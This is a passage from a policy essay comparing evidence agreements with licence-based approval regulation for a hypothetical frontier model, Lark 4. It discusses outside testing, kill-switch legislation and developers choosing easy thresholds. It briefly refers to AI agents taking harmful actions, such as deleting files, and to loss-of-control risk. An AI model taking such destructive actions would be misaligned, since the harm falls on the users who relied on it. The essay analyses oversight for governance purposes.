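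This reply fails if Larkfield doesn't want to wait. The agreement can state that Larkfield should not release Lark 4 after a bad result on biological weapons, but the security agency could only object if the company went ahead. Refunds and extra approvals are credible penalties for deleted files, but they are weak penalties when a single failure might kill thousands of people.

### Questions that are too easy

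Larkfield has to agree to the questions and knows its model better than anyone else involved, so it will probably argue for thresholds it expects to meet. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports a similar complaint about a draft law that Anthropic reportedly gave to American lawmakers. The draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, and critics said it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

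To guard against this, the decision-makers write the questions, and Larkfield may object only that a study is unfeasible or unsafe. Every party also records how likely it thinks a bad answer is. If they all put the chance at 1%, the question probably isn't worth a large study unless the harm would be severe. These estimates become public with the results. A developer that called a threshold demanding while privately expecting to pass easily would therefore have to explain the discrepancy or knowingly record a false estimate.

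The reply depends on having outsiders who know enough to ask hard questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which commented on a governance proposal by OpenAI, found that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions for assessors did not yet exist. Larkfield can also refuse to sign.

### Approval regulation

The main alternative to an evidence agreement is approval regulation, in which a developer needs a licence to release a model. *Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed version. Its historical example is a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

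Salvador's scheme follows the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would need permission to begin training and again to release the model. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. The regulator would then repeat a sample of the experiments with full access to the model. After release, it would inspect the developer and could suspend or revoke the certificate.

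The timing would also suit an evidence agreement, because training takes months and the parties could agree on their questions during it without delaying the release. Salvador also warns that very specific requirements can leave out important dangers while creating an illusion of safety. That warning applies to Lark 4's two objectives as much as to a licence.

His proposal seemed ambitious in 2024, but the idea has since gained support. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which cites it, argues that approval regulation would be constitutional in the United States. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also proposed that the government be able to block or reverse releases that posed unacceptable risks.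 He had previously favoured transparency laws because he thought the risks were too unclear to regulate precisely, but he now considers them clear enough. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also want outside testing before release.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same rules. The agency would probably have too few experts, so queues are a real risk. But finding out whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon is worth a delay of a few weeks. The argument about China is harder to answer, because an American licence would not stop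 a Chinese developer from releasing an equally dangerous model.

Congress has not settled the matter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that senators were drafting a power to block unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and by late September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*).

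The American government restricts some models case by case. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government can stop a dangerous model quickly this way, but the developer doesn't learn beforehand what evidence would be good enough.

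A licence handles catastrophic risks much better than an evidence agreement does, because the regulator can refuse to grant one. It is less useful for most of the other questions. Licensing Lark 4 would not have shown the regulator whether the model suits a particular bank, or how its agents behave after five months of ordinary work. The regulator could combine the two by making Lark 4's evidence objectives a condition of the licence. Larkfield would then risk losing the licence if it missed a deadline, which is a stronger incentive than anything in the draft.

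The agreement is probably adequate for the harmful actions of agents, even without a licence, because customers can see many of the failures, restore approvals and change suppliers, and most of the damage falls on people who chose to use the model. Advice is not enough when the harm would be severe and irreversible, would fall mainly on people who had no say, and might happen before anyone could respond. In those cases, someone other than the developer needs the power to refuse a release.

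The same applies if Larkfield wants to publish Lark 4 for anyone to download. Larkfield could not restore approvals or withdraw the hacking abilities on other people's computers, so none of the remedies in the agreement would work. Stein and colleagues add that records of use would be hard to collect when many small users run their own copies. A bad result six months after release would come too late to change anything, so the decision to publish would have to rest on evidence gathered beforehand.
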